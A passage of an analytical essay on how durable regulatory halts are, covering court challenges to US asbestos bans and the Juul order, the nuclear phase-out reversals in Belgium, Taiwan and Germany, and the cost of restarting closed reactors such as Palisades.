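The judges later clarified that the surviving ban covered only products that were already off the market on 12 July 1989. Products that companies had stopped making because of the ban became legal again. The halt therefore held only where no current producer or customer would lose anything. According to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), both surviving parts of the ban were still in force 35 years later, covering flooring felt, several kinds of asbestos paper and all new uses.

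### The 2024 asbestos ban

Congress rewrote the test in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome." EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and if it does, restrict it enough to remove that risk. According to AIHA's *EPA Finalizes Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2024), the first rule under the new process was a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that the United States still imported.

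By then American consumption of raw asbestos was less than 0.1% of its peak in the early 1970s. The main users were eight chlorine plants owned by three companies. EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at about $6,000 a year, while the net cost to chlorine makers was up to $7 million a year at the same discount rate. EPA could not quantify some other health benefits, but a ban with these estimated costs and benefits would have had little chance under Smith's reading of the old statute.

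In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering whether the asbestos ban went "beyond what is necessary" (The Independent, 2025). Three weeks later it withdrew its request to put the case on hold (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EPA Withdraws Motion to Hold Asbestos Case in Abeyance*). Opponents of asbestos had protested, and EPA said it would defend the ban after all (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*).

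On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban for lack of standing. The chemical industry's associations had barely addressed standing in their opening brief and had not shown which companies were their members when they sued. The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026) reports in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that Olin, the only directly regulated company in the case, had withdrawn in May. Groups that wanted a stricter ban also lost. The steelworkers' union had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one, and the judges said the firefighters' claim of increased risk was conjecture.

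The phase-out therefore continues, but no court has approved EPA's reasons for it. The court might have rejected them. In September 2026 it had vacated what Engelhardt called a similar EPA rule, on the solvent methylene chloride. That rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The 2016 amendments have made bans easier to justify, but companies can still get bans overturned in court.

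### The order against Juul

The law required e-cigarettes to have FDA authorisation, but Juul had been on sale since 2015 under a policy of delayed enforcement. Filter's *FDA Scraps Its Juul Marketing Denials; Authorization Now Possible* recounts that by 2018 Juul dominated the American market and critics accused it of appealing to teenagers. To win authorisation, a company must show that selling its product is appropriate for the protection of public health, taking into account both users and non-users.

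On 23 June 2022 the FDA refused Juul's applications and ordered its products off the market because, it said, the company had not provided enough evidence about their toxicity (FDA, 2024). The next day a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily suspended the order to give the judges time to consider Juul's request, without expressing a view on who was right. In early July the FDA itself suspended the order while it reviewed the applications again. Reuters' *US FDA rescinds market denial order for Juul products* (2024) dates the stay to a month after the order, which probably refers to the FDA's own suspension.

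The FDA withdrew the order in June 2024, returning Juul's applications to pending status. It cited new court decisions about similar refusals and its further review of the company's information, in toxicology and other fields (6abc, *FDA reverses order taking Juul vaping products off the market in US*). It authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products in July 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market*, 2025) and a newer version, Juul2, in August 2026 (FDA, *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*).

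No court found a defect of either kind in the 2022 order. The FDA's account suggests that its first review was incomplete, though fear of losing in court may also have influenced the agency. Senators objected in a letter from Senator Durbin's office (2025) that Juul had started the epidemic of teenage vaping and that the law puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. Despite that burden, suspensions of the order let Juul keep selling its products for three years while the FDA considered more evidence.

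### How judicial review affects durability

| | Drilling moratorium | 1989 asbestos ban | Juul order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from halt to first suspension | 25 days | 27 months | 1 day |
| Form of relief | Preliminary injunction | Final ruling | Temporary stay |
| Defects of procedure | Misleading account of what experts had reviewed | Key estimates added after the hearings; limited cross-examination | None found by a court |
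| Defects of evidence | No support for the depth limit or for stopping every rig | Milder measures not costed; dangers of substitutes ignored | None found by a court |
| Agency's response | New order within three weeks | No new ban until 2024 | Withdrawal, then authorisation |

How quickly a court suspends an order is weak evidence of the quality of the agency's reasons. The drilling and Juul orders took effect at once, so the companies could point to immediate losses. A phase-out gives producers less reason to seek emergency relief, but it may give a court time to cancel the later stages before they begin.

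Judicial review gives agencies more reason to avoid mistakes, and it gives people who lose their work to a halt more reason to accept it. EPA, for example, had not checked whether crashes caused by asbestos-free replacement brakes could kill more people than its ban saved in workshops, and Salazar's department had misrepresented its own experts.

A halt that survives court review should be harder to challenge, because later challengers must overcome a ruling in its favour. The upheld parts of the 1989 asbestos rule fit this, although the lack of remaining customers probably helped more. The July drilling order is weaker evidence, since Salazar lifted it after three months. The 2024 asbestos ban has gained less protection from its win in court, because the ruling was about standing and set no precedent that EPA's reasons were sound.

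Agencies can prepare for court review by recording which milder measures they considered and why those would fail, but this takes time. Salazar repaired his order in 20 days because the gaps were mostly in the explanation. EPA took from 2016 to 2024 to evaluate the risks of chrysotile and finish the ban, and people kept using it in the meantime.

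## Changes of government and of need: nuclear phase-out laws

The main threat to a nuclear phase-out law is usually a later parliament rather than a court. Closing a country's nuclear power stations takes decades, long enough for governments, fuel prices and foreign threats to change several times. Germany has closed all its reactors and restarted none. Taiwan also closed all its reactors, but its government is preparing to restart some. Belgium has closed five of its seven reactors, and its government is trying to buy all seven.

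### Belgium's law and its exceptions

Belgium's law of January 2003 came out of a coalition agreement with the Green party, according to S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025). The reactors dated from 1974 to 1985, so the law's 40-year limit on their operation would close none of them before 2015. The ministers who passed the law left the closures to their successors but tried to limit what those successors could do in an emergency. Article 9, in the official gazette, the Moniteur belge (2003), allowed the government to take special measures if the electricity supply was at risk. These measures could override the main articles of the phase-out only in a case of force majeure, meaning an event outside anyone's control.

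Article 9 restricted ministers but not parliament, which amended the law in 2013 and 2015 to let the three oldest reactors run for ten more years. Environmental groups challenged the 2015 extension because the government had not assessed its environmental effects. In 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the extension but allowed the reactors to run until the end of 2022 while parliament corrected the law.

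In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belgium's government, which included the Greens, decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, open until 2035. It kept the 2025 deadline for the others, according to The Brussels Times' *House approves end to nuclear phase-out legislation*. Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023, during an energy crisis, although each was nearly as large as the two being kept. Safety concerns probably made them harder to defend. In 2012 inspectors had found thousands of small flaws in the steel of both pressure vessels. The regulator later judged them safe to run, but cities across the border in Germany and the Netherlands campaigned against Tihange 2.

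Even the extension of two reactors took three years. The government signed a final agreement with Engie, the French company that owns most of the fleet, in December 2023. The European Commission then investigated the state aid and approved it in February 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Belgium*. Engie had been directing its new Belgian investment towards renewables and gas since 2021, so the government had to offer it incentives to agree to the extension. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the state became half-owner of the two reactors and took over responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion.

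### Repeal without reopening

The phase-out law itself lasted until the government changed. In the 2024 elections, parties that favoured nuclear power gained at the expense of the Greens. That July, Mathieu Bihet, who later became energy minister, introduced a bill to revoke the law. According to its summary, published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, geopolitical changes threatened the electricity supply and jobs, and Belgium also needed nuclear power to fight climate change. A new coalition took office in early 2025, and the bill passed in May. The Greens voted against it, and the Socialist Party and the far-left Workers' Party accounted for most of the 31 abstentions. The new law also deleted the word "phase-out" from the title of the old one.

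Tihange 1 still closed in September 2025, and Doel 2 closed by December. The repeal removed a prohibition but did not require Engie to run any reactors. In January, Engie's Vincent Verbeke had called it "unthinkable" to operate even the two newest reactors beyond 2035. Extending a reactor's life also takes preparation. For Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Engie's subsidiary Electrabel submitted safety studies in December 2024, then stopped each reactor for more than three months of inspection and maintenance.

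On 30 April 2026 the government therefore signed a letter of intent to buy Engie's whole Belgian nuclear business, including the five closed reactors and the staff, and to take on the cost of decommissioning. Dismantling stopped so that "all options remain available to the Belgian State", according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian government in talks to take over nuclear power plants*. Prime Minister Bart De Wever said the country needed more control over its energy supply. Turki (2026) reported in *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants* that war in Iran and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had been driving up energy prices for two months.

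The letter does not oblige anyone to complete the sale, and the nuclear regulator would have to approve it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Belgium moves toward nuclear takeover*. The two sides missed target dates of 1 October and 4 November because they disagreed about the price. They then set a new target of 12 December. De Wever has also prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover. The state would set the compensation and Engie could challenge it in court, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). Critics worry about safety and fear that the purchase will cost billions, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports.

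More than 18 months after the repeal, Belgium is running only the two reactors that the previous government, which included the Greens, had decided to keep.

### Taiwan repeals a deadline and keeps the policy

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot*, all of the island's working plants were built under the authoritarian rule of the DPP's rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), so opposing the plants was also a way of opposing the regime. After winning power in 2016, the DPP planned to close the six reactors as their 40-year licences expired, and wrote a 2025 deadline into the Electricity Act.

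In November 2018 Taiwan's voters decided to remove the deadline for ending nuclear power. Days later President Tsai Ing-wen said her goal had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's goal to become nuclear free remains unchanged*, 2018). In January 2019 her economy minister ruled out extending the plants' lives, citing nuclear waste and opposition from local governments. The legislature deleted the deadline in May 2019 (Taipei Times, 2019). The deletion had little effect, because each reactor still needed a new licence to run beyond 40 years. In 2016 the state-owned operator, Taipower, had already withdrawn its application to extend the oldest plant's life because of the government's policy (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Taiwan*).

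Waste also made the policy hard to reverse. Cooling pools at the two northern plants, Chinshan and Kuosheng, were full of spent fuel. AmCham Taiwan's *Despite Referendum, Nuclear Power Faces 2025 Deadline* (2019) reports that two successive mayors of New Taipei City refused permits for dry storage because they feared it would become permanent. Both mayors belonged to the KMT, the more pro-nuclear party. One reactor at Kuosheng closed about six months early for lack of space. Maanshan, in the south, had room for another 20 years of fuel, but its licences ran out in 2024 and 2025 and the regulator's review took five years, so a government that wanted to keep it open would have had to apply almost at once.

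On 13 May 2025 the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, which together controlled the legislature, passed a law by 60 votes to 51 allowing 20-year licence renewals. The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed four days later as planned. President Lai Ching-te, Tsai's DPP successor, said the reactor could not keep running without a "substantive review", according to Focus Taiwan's *Nuclear reactor to close as planned despite law change* (2025).

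### Three referendums

| | November 2018 | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Delete the 2025 deadline | Let Maanshan operate again once the regulator confirms it is safe | Abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy |
| Same day as local elections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Votes for and against | 5.89 million to 4.01 million | 4.34 million to 1.51 million | 7.43 million to 4.56 million |
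| Share in favour | About 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Passed | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these proposals, Taiwan's pro-nuclear proposal of August 2025 won the largest majority but was the only one to fail. In Taiwan, the yes votes must outnumber the no votes and also equal at least a quarter of all eligible voters. Supporters fell about 660,000 votes short of that threshold, according to figures in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. The opposition blamed a rule the DPP introduced in 2019, which put referendums in August, during the school holidays, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*.

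A change later in 2025 allowed referendums on election days again. Turnout rose from under 30% to almost 63%, and a smaller majority was enough (Joule Post, *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes*, 2026). The earlier voting rules had thus protected the halt for a time. The higher turnout does not prove that voters were thinking hard about reactors. Political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue in the campaign and that the KMT had used it to bring out its own voters (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

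### The restart plans of 2026

Lai had begun to change course well before the vote. After the failed referendum in August 2025, he asked the regulator to set rules for safety reviews and asked Taipower to start inspecting its older units. In March 2026 he announced a process that could restart Maanshan and Kuosheng, citing electricity demand from AI, the European Union's carbon charge on imports and growing geopolitical risks. Chao reported in *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited* that an environmental group compared him to a smoker who declares he has quit after a day without a cigarette, then lights up again.

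The regulator finished reviewing the Maanshan plan in September. Safety inspections and assessments of ageing and earthquake risk remain, and the economy minister has given 2028 as the earliest restart date, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The November referendum did not speed this up. It did not authorise a restart or repeal any statute, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Chao's *Taiwan's Nuclear-Free Moment* notes that the nuclear-free goal is also in the Basic Environment Act and the Climate Change Response Act.

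The cabinet still has three exit conditions: assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. These are substantive but vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way. Supporters of a restart think dry storage at the plants would solve the waste problem, while opponents want a permanent disposal site. Taiwan has neither found such a site nor passed a law for choosing one for its most radioactive waste, according to *Taiwan's Nuclear Phase-out*, an account by Chao, Wei and Yang, campaigners at the Taiwan Climate Action Network. The account also cites polls in which about 60% of people want more nuclear power, while more than 60% consider it dangerous and would not accept a plant in their own neighbourhood.

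Supporters' main argument is security of supply. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, gets nearly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and has only 11 days of gas in reserve, so a Chinese blockade could quickly cause shortages. A reactor runs for many months on fuel already at the site. Opponents reply that a reactor would itself be a target in a war, like the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. They add that Maanshan stands beside a geological fault and that the money would be better spent on renewables and storage. A member of the network estimated that meeting the government's 2030 target for renewables would add about 62 billion kilowatt-hours a year, four times what Maanshan would produce. But Taiwan achieved only about two-thirds of its renewables target for 2025, so meeting the 2030 target would require a large improvement.

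### Germany's reversals

In June 2000 Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the electricity companies, and it became law in 2002. The law limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, and companies could move allowances from one plant to another. The Christian Democrats opposed the law. Their chancellor, Angela Merkel, formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats in 2009, and in autumn 2010 the new government gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones 14.

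Merkel reversed her own extension after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Within days she had the oldest reactors shut down for three months. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine in steps by the end of 2022. The vote restored the halt with a firmer timetable and the support of almost every party. Most of the votes against came from a left-wing party that wanted a faster exit.

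Germany's last three reactors still supplied about 6% of its electricity in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries. The Free Democrats, by then in government with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep them running, as did the Christian Democrats in opposition. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by allowing all three to run until 15 April 2023, without new fuel. They closed that day, as GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026) records. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the closure was wrong.

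### Why the German closure held

Germany's Greens had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, and a longer extension could have broken up the coalition. But party commitment does not fully explain the short extension, because the Belgian Greens were also in government when Belgium extended the operation of two reactors by ten years.

The German operators had less to gain from a change of plan than in 2010. They had sued over the 2011 law. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of it but awarded them compensation for some production allowances they could no longer use and for investments made after the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and they dropped their remaining claims. Under another agreement, the companies had paid the state about €24 billion to take over responsibility for storing nuclear waste. Keeping the reactors would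 have reopened both settlements.

The companies had also prepared for closure. They had not ordered fuel for 2023 and had planned staff departures around the closing date. The reactors had last undergone a full periodic safety review in 2009, because the law exempted plants about to close from the next one. In March 2022 the economy and environment ministries concluded that new fuel would not arrive until at least autumn 2023 and that the companies would want the state to carry the risks of longer operation.

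Engie also wanted the Belgian state to share its risks, and Belgium agreed. The countries differed in how much they relied on the reactors. Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant quoted by S&P Global, said the full Belgian phase-out would have removed about half of the national electricity supply in three years. Germany had already given up most of its nuclear power by 2022, and gas prices had fallen sharply by the time its last reactors closed. Taiwan's last reactor was producing only about 3% of the island's electricity. A phase-out in steps can make the final closure easier if the country has by then replaced the output of the reactors it closed earlier.

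The Christian Democrats returned to power in 2025, but with the Social Democrats as partners, and their coalition agreement did not include reviving nuclear power. By then, dismantling of the reactors was under way.

### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden's repeal also did not save existing reactors. After a referendum in 1980, parliament set 2010 as the end date for nuclear power, but it dropped the date in 1997 without having closed any reactors. One reactor closed in 1999 and another in 2005. In 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. No company built a replacement, and between 2015 and 2020 owners closed four more reactors because electricity was too cheap to justify the cost of safety upgrades. According to GRS, the government is now planning new reactors and considering whether the remaining six could run for 80 years.

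Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017 but set no closing dates for existing ones. The country's four remaining reactors may operate for as long as the regulator considers them safe. Operators and electricity users therefore do not face the loss of a working plant on a fixed date, which has probably reduced opposition to the ban. In 2024 the Swiss government still proposed lifting it, and the debate continued in 2026.

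### Which changes came first

| Decision | New government shortly before | Sudden shock shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Germany extends lifetimes, 2010 | Yes | No |
| Germany restores the phase-out, 2011 | No | Fukushima |
| Belgium keeps two reactors, March 2022 | No | Invasion of Ukraine |
| Germany allows a few more months, October 2022 | Yes, but with the Greens in it | Loss of Russian gas |
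| Belgium repeals its law, May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Taiwan allows licence renewals, May 2025 | No, but the opposition had won control of the legislature in 2024 | No |
| Taiwan begins its restart process, March 2026 | No | War in Iran |
| Belgium seeks to buy the reactors, April 2026 | No | War in Iran |

After a shock, governments mostly changed their plans for particular reactors, even when an anti-nuclear party was in office. The broad changes to the law in favour of nuclear power came after elections had changed the majority. With so few cases, this is only a pattern, and shocks and elections interact. Belgium's repeal came three years after the invasion of Ukraine, but the invasion had helped to turn voters against the Greens.

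The war in Iran explains less than the table suggests. Lai had asked for safety inspections six months before it began, and Belgium's new coalition had announced in February 2025 that it wanted the two newest reactors to run until 2045. The war probably made both governments act faster. In *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*, Liu (2026) reports that the war added more than NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) to Taipower's gas bill by the end of August 2026, and that business groups pressed for a restart.

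The effect of high energy prices is hard to separate from that of war, because gas became expensive in 2022 and 2026 for the same reasons that supplies became insecure. Climate policy explains little about when phase-outs were reversed, because governments were already trying to cut emissions when Germany chose to close its reactors in 2011 and while Taiwan was closing its own. Climate policy gave supporters of nuclear power a good argument, but the argument succeeded only after something else had changed.

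When Taiwan's legislature allowed licence renewals, growth in electricity demand was still mostly a forecast. The government expected AI to need 2.24 gigawatts by 2028, up from 0.24 in 2023, but average demand in early 2025 was about 1% higher than a year before, according to Argus Media. The forecast increase in AI demand is slightly more than the combined capacity of Maanshan's two reactors.

Public opinion also shifted, including among people who had supported the halt. In March 2026, 47.7% of DPP supporters thought the advantages of nuclear power outweighed the drawbacks, almost 14 percentage points more than five years earlier. This helps explain why Lai's change of policy provoked little protest inside his party. Campaigners at the Taiwan Climate Action Network also blame the change on pressure from the United States, which worries about a blockade and the supply of computer chips.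 Chang Chun-hao, a political scientist at Tunghai University, said there was no evidence that American pressure had caused it.

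## Dismantling and the cost of starting again

A parliament can repeal a phase-out law quickly, but a closed reactor cannot return to service until its owner also has fuel, an operating licence, qualified staff, suppliers and working equipment. The owner loses these at different rates, so the cost of restarting depends on how long the reactor has been closed and what the owner has done to it since.

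### What a closed reactor loses, and when

Fuel is the first thing to run short, and the shortage can begin before a reactor closes. Manufacturers make fuel to order for each type of reactor, and companies stop ordering it once they have a closing date. The owners of Germany's last reactors had stopped ordering by 2022.

A nuclear plant can lose its permission to operate within weeks of closing. In the United States, the owner certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has shut the plant permanently and removed the fuel from the reactor. After that, the licence lets the owner store fuel and dismantle the plant, but not run it. The plant is still intact at this point, so a willing regulator can restore permission to operate.

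Staff leave in the months after a plant closes, or sooner if they knew the closing date in advance. Control room operators qualify for a particular plant and need regular retraining, so even those who come back cannot resume work immediately.

A plant can also lose its place on the electricity grid. The owner of the Crane plant in Pennsylvania needed federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from another plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

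Suppliers last longer if similar reactors are running somewhere. In June 2026, a group of former German plant managers and other nuclear specialists wrote to their government that industry still knew how to service and fuel plants of German or similar design, because such plants were operating or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

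Removing the equipment takes longest, often well over a decade for a whole plant. But pipes and steam generators can corrode while idle, long before anyone removes them.

### Palisades

Palisades is a single 805-megawatt reactor on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022, nine years before its licence expired, because the company was leaving the wholesale electricity market, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Because the closure was a business decision rather than a safety halt, the case is evidence of what it costs to restart a reactor, but offers little evidence of how a ban collapses.

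Workers took out the fuel within weeks, and Entergy sold the plant to Holtec International for dismantling. Holtec began the work but took no irreversible steps, the Associated Press reported. Michigan officials, who did not want to lose the jobs or the electricity, encouraged the company to reopen the plant. In September 2023 an electricity cooperative, Wolverine, agreed to buy up to two-thirds of the output, and another, Hoosier Energy, took the rest. Holtec started applying for the necessary approvals later that year.

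Public money made the project possible. In September 2024 the US Department of Energy finalised a loan guarantee of $1.52 billion, which it pays out in instalments as the work passes agreed milestones. Five instalments between January and August 2025 came to about $325 million, according to figures in NEI Magazine. Michigan contributed another $300 million in two equal parts. The Trump administration continued paying out the federal loan that the Biden administration had approved.

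The NRC had to exempt Palisades from a rule that bars plants in decommissioning from restarting. On 25 August 2025 Holtec withdrew the two certifications of permanent closure, and Palisades became the first American nuclear plant to return from decommissioning to operating status. World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status* lists what the NRC had to reinstate, including the technical specifications, the emergency and security plans, and the maintenance and inspection programmes. In November, three environmental groups sued over the exemption, but a federal district court dismissed the case because only an appeals court could review it.

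The repairs took longer than the paperwork. Contractors reinforced tubes in both steam generators and cleaned out corrosive deposits. They also replaced the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor vessel, decontaminated the cooling system, overhauled the turbine generator and installed a new machine for handling fuel. Holtec expanded the work in several areas as it went along.

Holtec first aimed to restart the plant in the last quarter of 2025, then by the end of February 2026. After missing the second date, it said only that the plant would restart when ready. By July 2026 it had finished the major projects but still had more than 5,000 smaller tasks to do, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026).

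Fuel loading at Palisades began on 30 August (Nuclear News, *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades*, 2026). It stopped in September when one of the 204 fuel assemblies tilted after the crew placed it. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve it. At the end of October, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he hoped for a restart by the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*, 2026).

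The November date has also passed. On 30 November the reactor had all its fuel and a sealed lid, but it was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), Holtec must still finish and test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the coolant, start the nuclear reaction, connect to the grid and raise the power in stages. Holtec's contracts require the plant to be in service by March 2027.

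By early December 2026, four and a half years had passed since the closure and about three since Holtec began seeking approval. Conditions for a restart were unusually good, since the owner wanted it, the state and two presidents supported it, customers had signed up in advance, and dismantling had hardly begun. A reactor closed because of safety fears would probably face more lawsuits and a more hesitant owner.

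### Crane and Duane Arnold

Two more American plants are following the same route, though neither closed over safety concerns. Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where the other reactor partly melted down in 1979. Crane did not run again until 1985, and its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. Duane Arnold, in Iowa, was due to close in October 2020 because other electricity was cheaper, but a storm damaged it that August and it has not run since.

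| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | May 2022 | 2019 | August 2020 |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Buyer of the electricity | Two rural cooperatives | Microsoft | Google |
| Planned return | By March 2027 | 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Approximate time out of service | Under 5 years | 8 years | 8½ years |

Constellation, which owns Crane, says the project is ahead of schedule. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026, but the company still needed an exemption and three licence amendments at that point, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold is further behind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) announced its financing in September, a month after the NRC issued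 a draft environmental assessment. The first restart, at Palisades, has made these later ones a little easier. Its environmental review took less than 12 months, and the other two drew on it, according to PNNL (2026), the federal laboratory that helped with all three.

Constellation expects to spend $1.6 billion restarting Crane, which has a capacity of 835 megawatts, or about $1.9 million per megawatt. The newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts, at least seven times as much per megawatt. The comparison overstates Crane's advantage, because a new reactor should run for longer and Constellation has not finished spending. Still, the difference explains why a company would revive an old plant. It also suggests that dismantling helps a closure last, because each part the owner removes brings the cost of a restart closer to the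 cost of a new plant.

Whether a closed plant restarts depends as much on the value of its electricity as on the cost of repairs. McDermott (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that all three plants closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, and that technology companies will now pay extra for carbon-free power for data centres. She also quoted Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who objected that most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era. He thought owners could make the closed plants safe if they set the right standard and paid to meet it, but said this was not happening.

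### Japan's idle reactors

Japan required its old reactors to meet a new standard. It had 54 commercial reactors before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and no law closed them all. Some stopped in the earthquake, and most of the others shut down one by one for routine inspections and did not get permission to restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated again for just over a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

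A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued stricter rules in July 2013. Companies had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and for a long loss of power, and the rules applied to existing plants as well as new ones. The rules set a substantive condition for ending the halt, and the regulator checked each reactor separately. In 2024 it rejected Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

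Courts and local governments could keep reactors shut even when they met the rules. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu barred two reactors at Takahama from operating, one of which had been running, and a higher court lifted the order a year later. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor because of the risk from a volcano, but it reversed its decision the following September. Companies also seek the agreement of the prefecture's governor and the host town, although no statute requires it. Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, passed its main safety review in 2017. The regulator then barred its owner, TEPCO, from operating the plant for more than two years over security failures, and the governor of Niigata did not consent until November 2025.

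TEPCO, which also ran the Fukushima plant, restarted that reactor in January 2026. It was the fifteenth in Japan to return since the accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). After nearly 15 years, 28% of the original fleet had restarted. By the end of 2019, owners had decided to scrap 21 other reactors, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants, in some cases because the upgrades would have cost more than an ageing reactor could earn.

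The companies had kept the remaining reactors in condition to run and spent heavily on upgrades because they expected to use them again, so equipment was rarely what delayed a restart longest. Trust was the hardest thing to restore, and companies could still lose it. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and in July the regulator announced that the company had also tried to conceal data from investigators. In September Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned. Technical problems also continue. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reported that TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in November because of a construction fault.

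### Germany's half-dismantled reactors

German owners had no reason to keep their reactors ready, since the law required them to dismantle the plants. At Gundremmingen, where one reactor ran until the end of 2021, the owner blew up both cooling towers in October 2025. Both reactors at Isar in Bavaria, including one of the last three to close in April 2023, are being dismantled, and the operator is already planning a new use for the site, possibly involving nuclear fusion, according to ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026).

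Some engineers believe dismantling has not gone too far to reverse. The former managers who wrote to the government in June 2026 said that the recently closed plants could run again "from a purely technical point of view". They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group, a think tank, and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association. It concluded that up to 14 reactors could return if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027. Germany had 17 reactors before the Fukushima accident and closed eight in 2011, so the 14 must include at least five of those eight.

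That is a very optimistic estimate from groups that want the reactors back. The report urged a quick decision to prevent further damage, yet said the option would stay open for several years because even heavily dismantled plants could return. If so, "can return" must include plants that need a good deal of rebuilding. Schneider (2026), in *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the report, argued that it understated the costs and mostly ignored the legal and social setting.

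The managers themselves named non-technical obstacles to a restart. Parliament would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities would have to issue new permits, and someone would have to want to run the plants. Their letter acknowledged that the operators have no interest in doing so under present rules, but said other investors might. Dismantling has therefore protected the German closure by making a restart more expensive and by leaving the companies best placed to lobby for one with little to gain from it.

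### Whether to make a halt irreversible

Dismantling is one answer to time inconsistency. Once a plant has been dismantled, its owner and customers have to plan without it. The danger is that the halt may turn out to be a mistake.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the halt is mistaken, and L the loss from being unable to lift it in that case. If the danger is real, let r be the chance that a later government gives in to pressure and lifts the halt anyway, and H the harm that follows. Assume also that a later government would correct a mistaken halt if it still could. Then making the halt irreversible is worthwhile if

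(1 − p) · r · H > p · L.

If there is a 20% chance that the halt is mistaken and a 50% chance that a later government would give in, irreversible steps are worthwhile as long as H is more than half of L. If the chance of giving in is only 10%, H must be more than two and a half times L. Destroying equipment therefore makes most sense when the danger is well established and strong pushback is likely, and least sense early on, when a government has acted on weak evidence and expects to learn more.

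People's views of the German closure depend on how they judge the risk of an accident. The closure has survived an energy crisis, a change of government and a poll in which most people called it wrong. Those who think the reactors were dangerous can cite this in its favour, while those who think they were safe see it as evidence that the country can no longer correct an error at a reasonable price.

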